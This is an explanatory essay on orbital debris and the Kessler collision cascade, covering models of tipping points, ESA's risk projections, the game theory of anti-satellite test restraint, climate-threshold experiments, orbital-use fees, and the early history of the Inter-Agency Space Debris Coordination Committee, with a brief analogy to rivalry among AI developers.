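# Voluntary restraint among rivals facing a shared catastrophic risk: orbital debris, anti-satellite tests and AI

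## How one collision in orbit can lead to more

Space debris is any human-made object in orbit around the Earth that no longer works, including dead satellites, used rocket stages, and fragments from explosions and collisions. Debris endangers every country's satellites, because nobody can steer the fragments and they do not stay near where they broke off. Since the early 2000s the main spacefaring states, some of them military rivals, have agreed on guidelines for limiting debris. The guidelines are not binding under international law, and states and companies follow them only in part. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed satellites of their own in weapons tests. In April 2022 the United States pledged to give up tests that fire a missile from the ground, sea or air and leave debris in orbit, and other states have since made the same pledge.

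In spaceflight, as in several other fields, each rival gains by pressing on, but together they could ruin something they all need. The same may be true of companies competing to build the most capable AI systems, and of the governments behind them. How closely the two cases match depends partly on the physics of debris, which determines how widely the damage caused by one operator spreads and how long it lasts.

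### Speed, size and altitude

Low Earth orbit (LEO) is the region up to 2,000 km above the Earth. It contains most satellites and most debris. An object there has to travel at roughly 7 to 8 km per second to stay up, and it circles the planet in about 90 minutes to two hours. Some objects orbit near the equator and others pass over the poles, so their paths cross at all angles, and two of them can collide at 10 km per second or more.

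At that speed even very small objects do great harm, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. An aluminium ball 1 cm across weighs about 1.4 grams, but at 10 km per second it carries as much energy as a family car at 35 km per hour, concentrated at one point. Steel (2015), in *Assessment of the Orbital Debris Collision Hazard for Low-Earth Orbit Satellites*, expected "calamitous damage" to a working satellite from an object of this size. Engineers usually assume that a satellite shatters completely when an impact delivers more than about 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. By that rule, a solid aluminium ball 10 cm across at the same speed could break up a satellite of more than 1.5 tonnes. In the May issue of its *Annual Space Environment Report*, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) uses the term "catastrophic collision" only for collisions that completely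 destroy both objects.

Radars and telescopes can track only the larger pieces of debris. As of October 2026, more than 31,000 objects were being tracked in low Earth orbit, according to *Space is getting crowded. Here's the latest satellite report* (Whitt, 2026). There are more than 15,800 working satellites across all orbits, over 10,000 of them from Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX. The amount of smaller debris is estimated with models. ESA's model gives 1.2 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm and about 140 million smaller ones, according to FOD News' *ESA Space Environment Report*. Specialists worry most about the pieces between 1 and 10 cm. Shields can stop much of what is smaller than 1 cm, and operators can dodge what they can track, but most pieces in this range are too big for shields to stop and too small for radars to track.

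Air eventually brings debris down. A trace of the atmosphere reaches hundreds of kilometres up and slows every object that passes through it, so that the object sinks into denser air, slows further and at last burns up or falls to the ground. The air thins quickly with height. At about 250 km a fragment comes down within days or weeks. At 500 km it takes some years, at times more than a decade. At 850 km it takes a century or more. These are rough figures, since light, flat pieces fall sooner than compact ones, and an active sun swells the upper atmosphere and increases the drag. Near the top of the region the times become hard to picture: Hugh Lewis, a debris researcher at the University of Birmingham, puts them at 100,000 years around 2,000 km, as O'Callaghan (2026) reports in *If millions of satellites launch to space, is chaos the inevitable outcome?*

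Drag clears debris from the lowest orbits, but nearly all the debris from breakups in higher orbits stays there. Orbital Radar's *Kessler Syndrome* identifies the band from 700 to 1,000 km as the critical one because it is crowded and the drag there is too weak to clear it.

### The argument of 1978

In April 1976, 3,866 objects were in orbit around the Earth, according to *Collision frequency among non maneuverable objects* (2026). Space engineers at the time generally thought that the only danger came from the objects the American military tracked, and that it was small because there were so few of them in so much space. NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais disputed this in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978).

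They argued that as the number of satellites grows, so does the chance that two of them collide. A collision makes fragments that stay in orbit, where each one can strike another satellite and make more fragments. Over time a belt of debris grows around the Earth. Kessler had studied the asteroid belt, and they borrowed from theories of how collisions among asteroids made more asteroids. They estimated the collision rate by treating objects in orbit somewhat like molecules in a gas, so that the rate depends on how densely the objects fill a region, how large they are and how fast they move relative to one another.

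Kessler and Cour-Palais concluded that the debris belt could begin to form before 2000 and become a significant problem in the 21st century. Unseen fragments from past explosions would bring the date forward. Limiting launches and changing mission operations early could delay it considerably. Others later named this process the Kessler syndrome, and it is also called a collision cascade.

### A simple model and its tipping point

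One equation captures the core of the idea. Let N be the number of objects in some band of altitude, L the number that people add each year, τ (tau) the average number of years an object stays up, and k a collision rate. Then the yearly change in N is

dN/dt = L − N/τ + kN²

The term N/τ is the number of objects that fall out of orbit each year. If objects last 100 years on average, about one in a hundred comes down each year. The term kN² is the number of new fragments that collisions create each year. It contains the square of N because each collision involves a pair of objects, and doubling the number of objects makes about four times as many pairs. The rate k combines the chance that two given objects collide with the number of fragments per collision.

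Suppose that all launches stop, so that L is zero. The equation becomes dN/dt = N(kN − 1/τ), and the sign of the bracket decides everything. The population holds steady when kN equals 1/τ, that is, at

N = 1/(kτ)

Below this number, air drag removes objects faster than collisions create them, so the population shrinks. Above it, collisions make the population grow even if nobody launches anything. For example, with the invented values τ = 100 years and k = 0.000001, the threshold is 10,000 objects.

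| Objects in orbit | Fall out each year | New from collisions each year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80 | 64 | −16 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 120 | 144 | +24 |

Starting from 12,000 objects, the equation gives about 125 years for the number to double and only about 30 more for it to double again. In the early decades the number would rise by 0.2 per cent a year, which an observer might easily miss.

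Altitude affects the threshold through τ, because objects stay in orbit longer at higher altitudes. With the same invented k, the threshold is 200,000 objects in a band where they last five years and 2,000 in a band where they last 500 years. A population that is below the threshold in a low band can therefore be well above it in a higher one.

Launches lower the threshold above which the population keeps growing. In the example, adding 16 objects a year lowers it from 10,000 to 8,000, and below that the population settles at 2,000. If people add more than 25 a year, there is no stable level and the population grows from any starting point. *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this idea, defining the carrying capacity of a band as the largest launch rate it can sustain while its fragment count stays steady at a low level.

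The model treats a nine-tonne rocket stage and a loose bolt as the same kind of object, although the stage is much easier to hit and yields far more fragments. It leaves out explosions, which create debris without a collision, as well as working satellites' ability to dodge and the debris that sinks from one band into the next. It also treats collisions as a smooth, continuous process, whereas real ones are rare and happen by chance. The usual models separate intact objects from fragments but often keep this smoothness. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) includes chance and finds that an unlucky run of collisions can set off a cascade even when the population is below the threshold given by the smooth equations. The threshold is therefore better read as a zone of rising danger, and a population below it is not necessarily safe.

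### The collision of 2009

On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a Russian military satellite that had been dead for years, collided over Siberia at more than 11 km per second. It was the first accidental collision between two intact satellites. Both broke up, leaving about 2,000 new fragments by Orbital Radar's count, more than any other event except the Chinese weapons test of 2007.

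The satellites collided at 790 km, but their fragments spread to other heights. A collision throws some pieces forward along their path, which raises the far side of their orbits, and others backward, which lowers it. According to *Space Sustainability* (2026), the debris clouds eventually stretched from 200 to 1,700 km, across almost all of low Earth orbit. Satellites from countries that had no part in the accident have shared their orbits with the pieces ever since. Sixteen years later, ESA still counted the fragments of each satellite as a separate class in its statistics on conjunctions (close approaches between two objects in orbit).

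The collision confirmed the first part of the 1978 argument, that satellites do collide by accident and that one collision spreads fragments widely. It does not prove that a cascade is under way. ESA finds that break-ups other than collisions are still the main source of debris. It counts an average of 9.8 unintended break-ups a year over the last two decades, many of them explosions of leftover fuel or failures of known faulty designs. Only about 1.5 of those a year matter much after accounting for how long their fragments last. A cascade in the strict sense would begin to show when collisions produced more debris than these other sources.

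### What ESA projects

In the May 2026 issue, ESA simulates low Earth orbit over 200 years, starting from the objects in orbit on 1 January 2025. Because collisions happen by chance, ESA ran each scenario 100 times and compared the outcomes.

In one scenario, there are no further launches and explosions die out within 18 years. The amount of debris in low Earth orbit still grows because the objects already there keep colliding. In the simple model, L is zero and dN/dt is positive. This result is for the region as a whole, so low bands can still empty within years if higher bands gain debris faster than the low ones lose it.

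In the other scenario, launches, explosions and the removal of old satellites continue as they have in recent years. The number of collisions then grows exponentially, which ESA warns could lead to a cascade "over the next centuries". Any loss of the orbits would be gradual. Operators would first have to dodge debris more often, fit heavier shields and replace the occasional lost satellite. Whoever did most to cause the cascade would probably have left the business, or died, long before its worst effects.

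ESA also calculates a risk index for each object by multiplying the probability of a catastrophic collision by its severity. It measures severity by simulating the cloud of fragments and adding up the chances that the cloud hits each of a sample of typical spacecraft within 25 years. Dead objects account for 96 per cent of the total risk, and used rocket stages alone for 65 per cent. The risk is most concentrated at around 850 km, where air drag takes a century or more to remove anything. Much of it therefore comes from launches in past decades, and good behaviour by today's operators does not reduce that part.

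ESA judges how much risk is too much by comparing the index with a threshold of 1, which represents the future that would follow from 2014 launch traffic if operators kept closely to the debris guidelines. The agency concedes that any such target is subjective. ESA's *Sounding the alarm* (2025) put the index already at 3 for behaviour in 2014 and at 4 for behaviour at the time of publication. The May 2026 issue again gave 4 if present trends continue.

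In September 2026 the agency revised that figure, and ESA (2026) reported in its summary that the long-term effect of current activities had become an order of magnitude worse in a single year. The agency shortened its projections from 200 to 100 years, and the numbers of objects and collisions still grew uncontrollably. A Taiwanese news report, *歐盟太空總署警告：衛星發射屢創新高 太空垃圾碰撞風險激增* (林, 2026), puts the new index at 50, up from about 4. The index describes a projected future, and it rose because ESA based the projection on heavier traffic, not because the orbits became ten times fuller in a year. In 2025 alone there were more than 300 launches and more than 4,000 new satellites. An index that can change this much in a year is a poor forecast for any particular date, but it is a fair warning about the direction. The new value may even be too low, since ESA leaves out every project still in preparation,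 while O'Callaghan counts plans for nearly two million satellites, against about 15,000 in orbit now.

Launching less would not be enough to stop the growth. ESA holds that debris will also have to be removed. Models suggest that removing about five large objects a year from the crowded bands would stabilize the debris population, according to Orbital Radar. *Averting 'Gravity'* reports that, as of 2026, nobody has removed any, and that the missions closest to doing so each target one or a few objects.

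### How near the threshold is

Specialists broadly accept the mechanism. According to Aerospace America, the magazine of an American engineering society, they disagree on whether the cascade has begun and on how much it will hamper spaceflight if it has.

Kessler is among the more worried. In 2001 he and a colleague, Phillip Anz-Meador, calculated two limits on the number of intact objects in each altitude band. Above the "unstable" limit, fragments increase to a new, higher level. Above the "runaway" limit, they increase without end, assuming the number of intact objects stays the same. The February 1999 catalogue already exceeded the runaway limit near 900 and 1,400 km. *Critical number of spacecraft in low Earth orbit* (Lewis and Kessler, 2025) reassessed the limits using data from real break-ups. The space-business newsletter Payload reported in *There are too many spacecraft in LEO*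 that, according to the new results, the whole band from 600 to 1,000 km exceeds the unstable limit and the part from 800 km up exceeds the runaway limit.

According to New Space Economy's *Debris or Destiny* (2026), Lewis nevertheless says that a cascade is not imminent, although he calls the orbits "stressed and losing resilience". This is consistent with the orbits being past a tipping point, which means that the debris population will move toward a cascade if nothing changes. That can happen very slowly when objects stay in orbit for a century or more.

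Estimates of how many satellites the region could hold are further apart still. O'Callaghan cites a 2022 study that estimated 12.6 million between 200 and 900 km, and a 2024 study that estimated 10 million to 100 million. Kessler and Lewis, by contrast, find that a few thousand objects have already crossed the runaway limit. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions. The high estimates assume that satellites fly in neat, coordinated shells, and they allow for hundreds of thousands of collisions a year, with parts of the region unusable. The low ones are for high-altitude bands full of dead objects that cannot dodge. Miles Lifson of the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, worked on both of the high estimates. He told O'Callaghan that there probably is a capacity, but that the number of satellites is "a really ill-posed way to think about it", since so much depends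 on how often satellites fail, how well they avoid one another and how high they fly.

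## When restraint pays for a single state

Debris harms everyone who uses low Earth orbit, but each government decides for itself whether to add to it. Suppose a government is considering a destructive test, meaning a trial of an anti-satellite weapon that breaks up an object in orbit. The test has some benefit for the state, B: its engineers learn whether the weapon works, and its rivals see that it does. The debris does a total amount of harm, D, to all users of space over the years it stays up. Only a share of that harm, s, falls on the state that tests. A government that cares only about its own country will test when

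B > s·D

A government that cared equally about all countries would compare B with the whole of D. Economists call the part of D that falls on other countries an external cost. They have applied the same reasoning to fisheries and air pollution, and some models of a race between AI developers have a similar form. For debris, Singer and Musacchio (2010) argue in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* that each nation pays the full cost of its own preventive measures but gets only part of the benefit, so nations tend to do too little.

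This example uses invented figures for three states, called Large, Medium and Small after their stakes in orbit. Large bears 60 per cent of any harm from debris, Medium 15 per cent and Small 5 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent falls on everyone else. Each state would gain 10 units from conducting an anti-satellite test.

| State | Share of harm | Own harm if D = 100 | Choice | Own harm if D = 2 | Choice |
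|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60% | 60 | abstains | 1.2 | tests |
| Medium | 15% | 15 | abstains | 0.3 | tests |
| Small | 5% | 5 | tests | 0.1 | tests |

When D is 100, Small gains a net 5 by testing and the rest of the world loses 95. A state does better by not testing if its share of the damage exceeds B/D, here 10 per cent.

If the states choose targets so low that air drag clears the fragments within weeks, D falls to 2. B/D is then 5, and since no share can exceed 1, even a state that owned every satellite would test. Three low tests cause total harm of 6, compared with 100 from Small's single high test. But the states have only changed where they test, and concern about debris gives them no reason to give up the weapons.

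### How large the stakes are

All three quantities are hard to measure. For s, Singer and Musacchio used launch records from 2001 to 2009 for twelve space users, counting Europe as one. The largest user had 34 per cent of launches to low Earth orbit and the smallest had 0.4 per cent. The shares have since changed greatly. Starlink now makes up roughly 70 per cent of all working satellites, which gives the United States by far the largest stake. China's stake should grow, because its Guowang and Qianfan constellations are planned to have more than 28,000 satellites between them, according to *Averting 'Gravity'*. By the rule above, that should make China more reluctant to create debris.

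However, the number of satellites a state has is only a rough guide to how much it stands to lose from debris. Starlink satellites fly low, and SpaceX is lowering many of them further to avoid debris, so fragments at 850 km threaten them less than they threaten the weather satellites that orbit near that height. A country with only a few satellites may also depend on them heavily, for example to warn of a missile attack.

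D depends on how much weight a government gives to the future, because much of the harm from a break-up in a high orbit comes decades or centuries later. Economists express this with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later losses count for less. At 2 per cent, which Singer and Musacchio give as common in climate models, a loss 200 years away counts for about 2 per cent of its full value, compared with about 60 per cent at a rate of 0.25 per cent. Their figure of $1 million for the harm done by leaving one dead satellite between 900 and 1,000 km requires the lower rate. A government concerned only with the next war would put D far lower.

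The size of B is in dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that it is small. If that is right, even a state with a small stake has little reason to test. But Bongers and Torres (2024), in *Star Wars*, attribute the spread of space weapons to the high and growing strategic value of space. The more a country's armed forces rely on satellites, the more its rivals gain from being able to destroy them. Growth in space activity therefore raises both B and s·D, and it is unclear which rises faster.

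The rule also assumes that a government is indifferent to the harm it does to others, but a hostile government may welcome that harm. Jain and Rao (2022), in *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management*, note that a nation might prefer to see debris destroy a rival's satellites despite the risk to its own. If Medium counted a quarter of Large's loss of 60 as a gain to itself, its benefit from a high test would rise from 10 to 25. It would then test, because that benefit exceeds its own harm of 15.

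### Retaliation and reputation

The analysis so far treats each state as deciding once and alone. Real rivals deal with each other for decades, and one state's test can lead to another's. Suppose two equal rivals can each test in every round of a long contest. A test benefits the tester by 10 and harms its rival by 14, because the rival has to protect or replace its satellites. If neither tests, both get nothing. If both test, each ends up with 10 − 14 = −4. Yet in any single round, each does better by testing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Loverro, Chow and colleagues (2022) use it to analyse anti-satellite testing.

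The result can change if the rivals face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each rival abstains as long as the other does, and tests in every later round once the other has tested. A state that breaks the truce gains 10 now and loses 4 in each later round. If it values each round at 80 per cent of the one before, the later losses add up to 16 and the truce holds. At 50 per cent they add up to 4, so the state does better by testing. The truce breaks down when that percentage falls below about 71.

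Weapons tests fit this model imperfectly. A state gains less from testing a weapon it has already shown to work, so its threat to test again is weaker. The threat also works only if the state making it, such as Large, would abstain if its rivals did. If Large would test anyway, its rivals gain nothing by holding back.

A state also gives up less when the rule forbids less. Three months before the United States made its test pledge, Loverro and colleagues urged it to renounce only debris-producing tests against objects in orbit, and called this narrowness "a central feature, not a flaw". A state under such a rule can still develop the weapon and fire it at an empty point in space, so the B it forgoes is only the extra value of hitting a real satellite.

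A test also brings a loss of reputation, R, such as other governments' anger or their reluctance to cooperate on unrelated matters. The state then tests when B > s·D + R. In the example, an R above 5 would stop Small from testing high, and an R above 9.9 would stop it from testing low. R need not be smaller for a lower test, so a norm (a standard of behaviour that states generally accept as right) might restrain states to which the debris alone matters little. There is some laboratory evidence that reputation affects behaviour. *Stabilizing the Earth's climate is not a losing game* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2006) reports that players gave more to a climate protection fund when the others could see what they gave.

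### Agreements that cover only some states

States can also agree to count each other's losses. Singer and Musacchio modelled this for post-mission disposal, which means removing a satellite from a busy orbit once its work is done. They assumed that removal costs between nothing and $1 million, depending on the satellite, and prevents $1 million of harm, so it is always worth doing for the world as a whole. A nation acting alone counts only its own share of the harm. If it bears 34 per cent, it counts $340,000 and removes only the 34 per cent of its satellites that cost less than that to remove. If it bears 0.4 per cent, it removes almost none. On their launch figures, the twelve users acting alone would remove about 19 per cent of the satellites they would remove if they acted as one.

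The two researchers then checked all 4,096 possible groupings for stability, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. With payments allowed between members, 1,280 groupings were stable. The best of these reached 46 per cent of full removal. Its members were the three largest launchers and the three smallest, which together had about 65 per cent of launches, so each took account of 65 per cent of the harm instead of only its own share. The other six launchers did almost nothing. The gain over acting alone is large, but it depends on payments between members, which would be hard to arrange between military rivals. The model also leaves out any wish to see a rival harmed.

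### A danger that everyone shares

Under the rule above, each test adds only its own harm. But a collision cascade has a tipping point, which changes the incentives. If one more step would trigger the cascade, the state that takes it brings the catastrophe on itself as well as on everyone else.

Jain and Rao's model has two stable outcomes for this reason. In one, every nation does nothing, since no nation could prevent the catastrophe alone. In the other, the nations share the cost of staying below the threshold equally, and none wants its own shortfall to cause the catastrophe. The second outcome is stable only if the damage is large enough compared with the cost of avoiding it. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each nation will do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs.

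Researchers have tested this on volunteers, mostly with climate change in mind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats the best-known design, which the German biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep their remaining money. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

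At a 90 per cent risk, paying is clearly better. Players who give €20 each keep €20 for certain, while players who give nothing keep €40 only one time in ten, worth €4 on average. At 50 per cent both options are worth the same, and at 10 per cent giving nothing is better. Even so, only five of the ten groups that faced the 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. When players in the repeat started with unequal sums, from €20 to €60, those who had less carried more of the burden.

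### When nobody knows where the danger lies

The players in that game knew exactly how much they had to raise. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined what happens when players do not. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2012), Barrett showed that, in theory, uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference to cooperation, but uncertainty about the position of the threshold usually destroys it. The experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) supported this. Groups that knew the threshold reliably avoided the danger, even if the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

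*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, helps explain why. Groups of ten could buy chips that represented emissions cuts. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

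A player who skips one expensive chip when the group is on course for exactly 150 saves €1 and forgoes a return of €0.05. If the threshold is known to be 150, skipping also costs the player €15, so nobody skips. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, skipping raises the chance of disaster by only about 1 percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15, so it pays to skip. The expected loss outweighs the saving only when the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

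The results were close to this. When the threshold was known, 80 per cent of groups reached it. No group succeeded when the threshold was known only to lie between 100 and 200, 135 and 165, or 140 and 160. When the range was 145 to 155, 40 per cent succeeded.

That game had a single round, so players could not learn from what the others did. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a longer version with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute over ten rounds, and a group that missed its threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these others received a warning that narrowed the range.

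| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 from the start | 90% |
| Threshold between $0 and $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | 70% |

The narrow warning seems to have helped, although with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent could be due to chance. Even after this warning, only 20 per cent of groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

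Talking also helps. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which three players in each group began with a handicap, and groups avoided disaster much more often when players could announce how much they planned to give. But these promises are less reliable when the threshold is uncertain. Across several such experiments, players who did not know where the threshold was pledged less than they had proposed for the group, and then gave less than they had pledged.

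Orbit is much closer to the uncertain case, because estimates of its limits vary widely. Jain and Rao regard this as a smaller obstacle than in climate policy, because engineers understand the growth of debris better than scientists understand warming, and engineers keep refining their estimates. Those estimates would have to become much more precise to match the narrow ranges in these experiments.

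The debris itself may not give much warning either. *Averting 'Gravity'* models satellites that get worse at dodging as fragments multiply, and finds that a band of orbits can settle with either little debris or a lot. When the launch rate passes the tipping point, the amount of debris stays low for a while and then jumps. To bring it back down, launches have to fall well below the rate that caused the jump, by 26 per cent in one example. More reliable avoidance manoeuvres raise the tipping point, but they also raise the cut needed to 39 per cent.

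### What student games can show about states

Hurlstone's players were staff and students of an Australian university, with an average age of 24, and they earned about $20 each. Their success rates are weak evidence of how likely governments are to cooperate. The comparisons between versions of the game are more useful, because players in each version had the same money and options but different information. Theory had also predicted the collapse, based on incentives that a government would face too, since a small saving today is certain and has only a tiny effect on a distant, uncertain threshold.

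The real problem is harder than the game in some ways. The players lost their money within the hour, whereas a cascade would take decades or centuries to do its worst damage. They also knew the exact range in which the threshold lay and had no reason to want each other to fail. In other ways the real problem is easier, because governments can retaliate, link one issue to another and negotiate for years.

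Governments also act through representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups elected players to decide for them and tended to choose selfish ones. These representatives held back their own contributions, but fairer players made up most of the shortfall, and the danger was averted.

The games resemble everyday debris prevention more than weapons tests. Prevention consists of many small contributions by many operators, and nobody notices if one is missing. Only a few states can carry out a destructive test, and others can trace each test to the state that did it. Fear of blame may therefore restrain a state even when nobody knows where the threshold is.

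### Satellites as an open-access problem

Most satellites belong to companies, which face the same gap between private and total cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a satellite costs 60 and would earn 100 in an empty orbit, and that each thousand satellites in orbit lower the expected earnings of every satellite by 1 because of collisions. Companies will keep launching until there are 40,000 satellites, when each earns 60 and nobody makes a profit. A single owner would stop at 20,000, where each satellite earns 80 and the fleet makes a profit of 400,000. One more satellite would then lower the others' total earnings by 20, so a fee of 20 per satellite would make competing companies stop at 20,000 as well.

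Economists call a resource open-access when nobody can keep new users out. In *The Economics of Orbit Use*, Rao and Rondina (2022) treat orbits this way because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents any state from claiming part of space as its property. In their main calculation, runaway growth of debris could begin between 2040 and 2184 if access stays open, and the date depends heavily on how much debris comes from collisions between pieces of debris. In one of their examples, where a destroyed satellite turns into 21 objects, even a sole owner seeking profit would cause runaway growth, because the early earnings outweigh the later loss. An owner who bears all the harm may therefore still not show restraint if the harm comes late.

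Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, calculated the right fee by combining a debris model with data on satellite profits. It would start at $14,900 per satellite per year in 2020 and rise by about 14 per cent a year to $235,000 in 2040. For comparison, the average satellite made a profit of about $2.1 million in 2015. With the fee, the long-run value of the industry in 2040 would be about $3 trillion instead of $600 billion. Each country could collect the fee from its own operators and keep the money, as long as all countries charged the same amount.

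They argue that removing debris would not have the same effect, because safer orbits attract more launches. If half of all debris disappeared every year at no cost, the industry would recover at most 9.5 per cent of the value it loses through open access, and in some cases it would lose a further 3 per cent. ESA's argument for removal concerns debris already in orbit, which a fee on new satellites does not remove.

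The paper presents its results as orders of magnitude. It assumes that a runaway cascade cannot happen, which probably makes the fee look less valuable than it is, and it lacks data on constellations of thousands of satellites. The fee covers only commercial operators, but 430 of the 1,957 satellites in orbit in December 2018 had acknowledged military users. It would do nothing about weapons tests.

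To put such a fee into practice, *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) proposes charging for each object according to the risk it adds, judged by its mass, its altitude, how long it will stay up, whether it can manoeuvre and how reliably its owner can dispose of it.

It adds that in a 2024 review the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development saw long-term gains from such charges but no settled way for countries to coordinate them without disadvantaging their own companies.

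Satellite operators take some protective measures voluntarily because losing a satellite costs them money. Bongers, Molinari and Torres (2026) find in *Optimal satellite shielding and orbital debris* that companies' spending on shields also reduces harm to others, but that companies spend less than a central planner would.

Jain and Rao suggest a way for countries to start limiting debris without a treaty. A company needs a country's permission to sell satellite services there, so each country can impose debris rules on foreign fleets as a condition of access to its market. When such rules shrink one fleet, others grow, but by less, so the total number of satellites falls. If enough old debris is already in orbit, every country in their model gains by imposing such rules, and a later treaty becomes easier to sustain. Their model leaves out national security. They concede that cooperation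 will be harder than they predict if states want to weaken each other's satellite industries, and easier if armed forces that depend on satellites want clean orbits.

### Whether orbit is a commons

These economists all treat orbit as a commons, a resource that many can use and no one can easily be kept from using, so the damage each user does falls on all. Governments disagree about the term. Silverstein and Panda (2021), in *Space Is a Great Commons. It's Time to Treat It as Such*, recount that the Obama administration spoke of "safeguarding the global commons", which included space, sea and air. The Trump administration declared that the United States "does not view [space] as a global commons", and Congress took the same position. China has used the phrase "global public domain", which is close to the description the United States rejected.

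The American declaration came in an April 2020 order defending the right to extract resources from the Moon and other bodies. "Commons" can suggest common property, which would give other countries a say over who may mine and on what terms. The economists mean only that users cannot legally exclude each other and that one user's debris endangers the rest. A government can accept both points without accepting that space is jointly owned.

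Silverstein and Panda think that what states call orbit still matters, because states that share a view of what it is will find it easier to agree on rules for traffic and debris. They cite the convention on cross-border air pollution, which the United States and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate during the Cold War. It shows that rivals can agree to limit damage to something they share. It is weaker evidence that they must first agree on what to call it, since the main space agencies published their debris guidelines in 2002 while that question was still open.

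## How rival space agencies agreed on debris rules

The 2002 debris guidelines trace back to a few faulty American rockets. In the late 1970s hardly anyone suspected where most debris came from. William Brown, a researcher who testified to the US Senate in 1978 on the future of space, wrote to Donald Kessler that Soviet "killer satellites" were ruining space. In *A Partial History of Orbital Debris*, Kessler recalls taking a random 4 per cent of the objects in the American military's catalogue and tracing them to their rockets. Six launches of the American Delta rocket accounted for about 20 per cent of the whole catalogue.

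The Delta rocket's second stage stayed in orbit after releasing its satellite. A single wall inside its tank separated the fuel from the oxidiser, which ignite on contact. Repeated heating and cooling could crack the wall months or years after launch, and the stage then exploded, often into a hundred or more pieces large enough to track. When another one exploded in January 1981, nearly three years after its launch, NASA ordered an investigation. From that August, operators restarted the engine after each mission to burn the leftover propellant. Engineers call this passivation, and it now also covers draining batteries and releasing pressurised gas. By 1993, when Kessler published his history, no Delta second stage launched since the change had exploded. Japan, which flew a rocket derived from the Delta, adopted the same procedure at NASA's suggestion.

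NASA, Kessler's own agency, was slow to back his work on debris. It twice abolished the division he worked in, and for a time his supervisor let him spend only 10 per cent of his hours on the subject. The first regular funding, $70,000, came in October 1979. Physical evidence helped more than calculations did. After a shuttle flight in June 1983, engineers found a crater 4 mm wide in a window. Titanium had melted into the bottom, which meant that something human-made had hit it. A year later Kessler and a colleague briefed Edward Aldridge, the Under Secretary of the Air Force, who did not seem to follow the argument until Kessler took the damaged piece of window out of his pocket. In February 1988 President Reagan directed all American space programmes to seek to minimise debris.

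### From separate talks to one committee

Europe had the same problem in November 1986, when the upper stage of an Ariane rocket exploded at an altitude of about 800 km. The explosion left 492 catalogued pieces, the largest debris cloud up to that time, according to Nicholas Johnson's *Origin of the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee*. Johnson was a NASA debris scientist who took part in much of what followed. NASA explained its remedy to the Europeans at a conference it held on exploding rocket stages in May 1987. That October, experts from NASA and ESA met at Rolleboise in France to compare results, and they went on meeting about once a year.

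A 1989 American government report recommended approaching other spacefaring countries as well. By the end of that year NASA had set up working groups with the Soviet Union and Japan, so its few debris specialists were attending three very similar series of meetings. According to Johnson, the time and travel required were a main reason for merging them. Japan joined the talks with ESA in 1991, and the Russians joined in April 1993. In October 1993, in Moscow, the heads of the American, Russian, European and Japanese delegations signed the founding document of the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC).

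Contact between rivals also revealed facts that had been kept secret. At a conference in Moscow in February 1992, Russian specialists disclosed that a Soviet television satellite had exploded in 1978 in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. No other country had detected the explosion.

China became involved in a similar way. In October 1990 the upper stage of a Long March rocket broke up a month after launch. NASA specialists visited China the following June and described how the Americans, Japanese and Europeans had changed their rockets to prevent such breakups. China's space agency joined the IADC in 1995. France, India and the United Kingdom followed in 1996, then Germany, Italy, Ukraine, Canada and South Korea, bringing the committee to thirteen members.

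Membership did not prevent another Long March stage of the same type from breaking up in 2000, as Orbital Debris Quarterly News (2000), NASA's debris newsletter, reported. Russia had more success with a type of small motor that had broken up 24 times since 1984. Specialists recognised the cause in the early 1990s. According to a later issue of Orbital Debris Quarterly News, none of the motors launched since 1996 was known to have broken up, partly because Russia had changed their design and operation.

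The committee's founding rules contained very little that could alarm a government. IADC's *Terms of Reference for the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee* (1997) gave its purpose as exchanging research and identifying ways to limit debris. Members had no obligations, not even to share data, and could leave at three months' notice. Admitting a new member required a unanimous vote, and the founders wanted to keep membership manageable. The agency hosting each meeting chaired it. Experts worked in four groups, on measurement, modelling, shielding and prevention, and then advised their own authorities.

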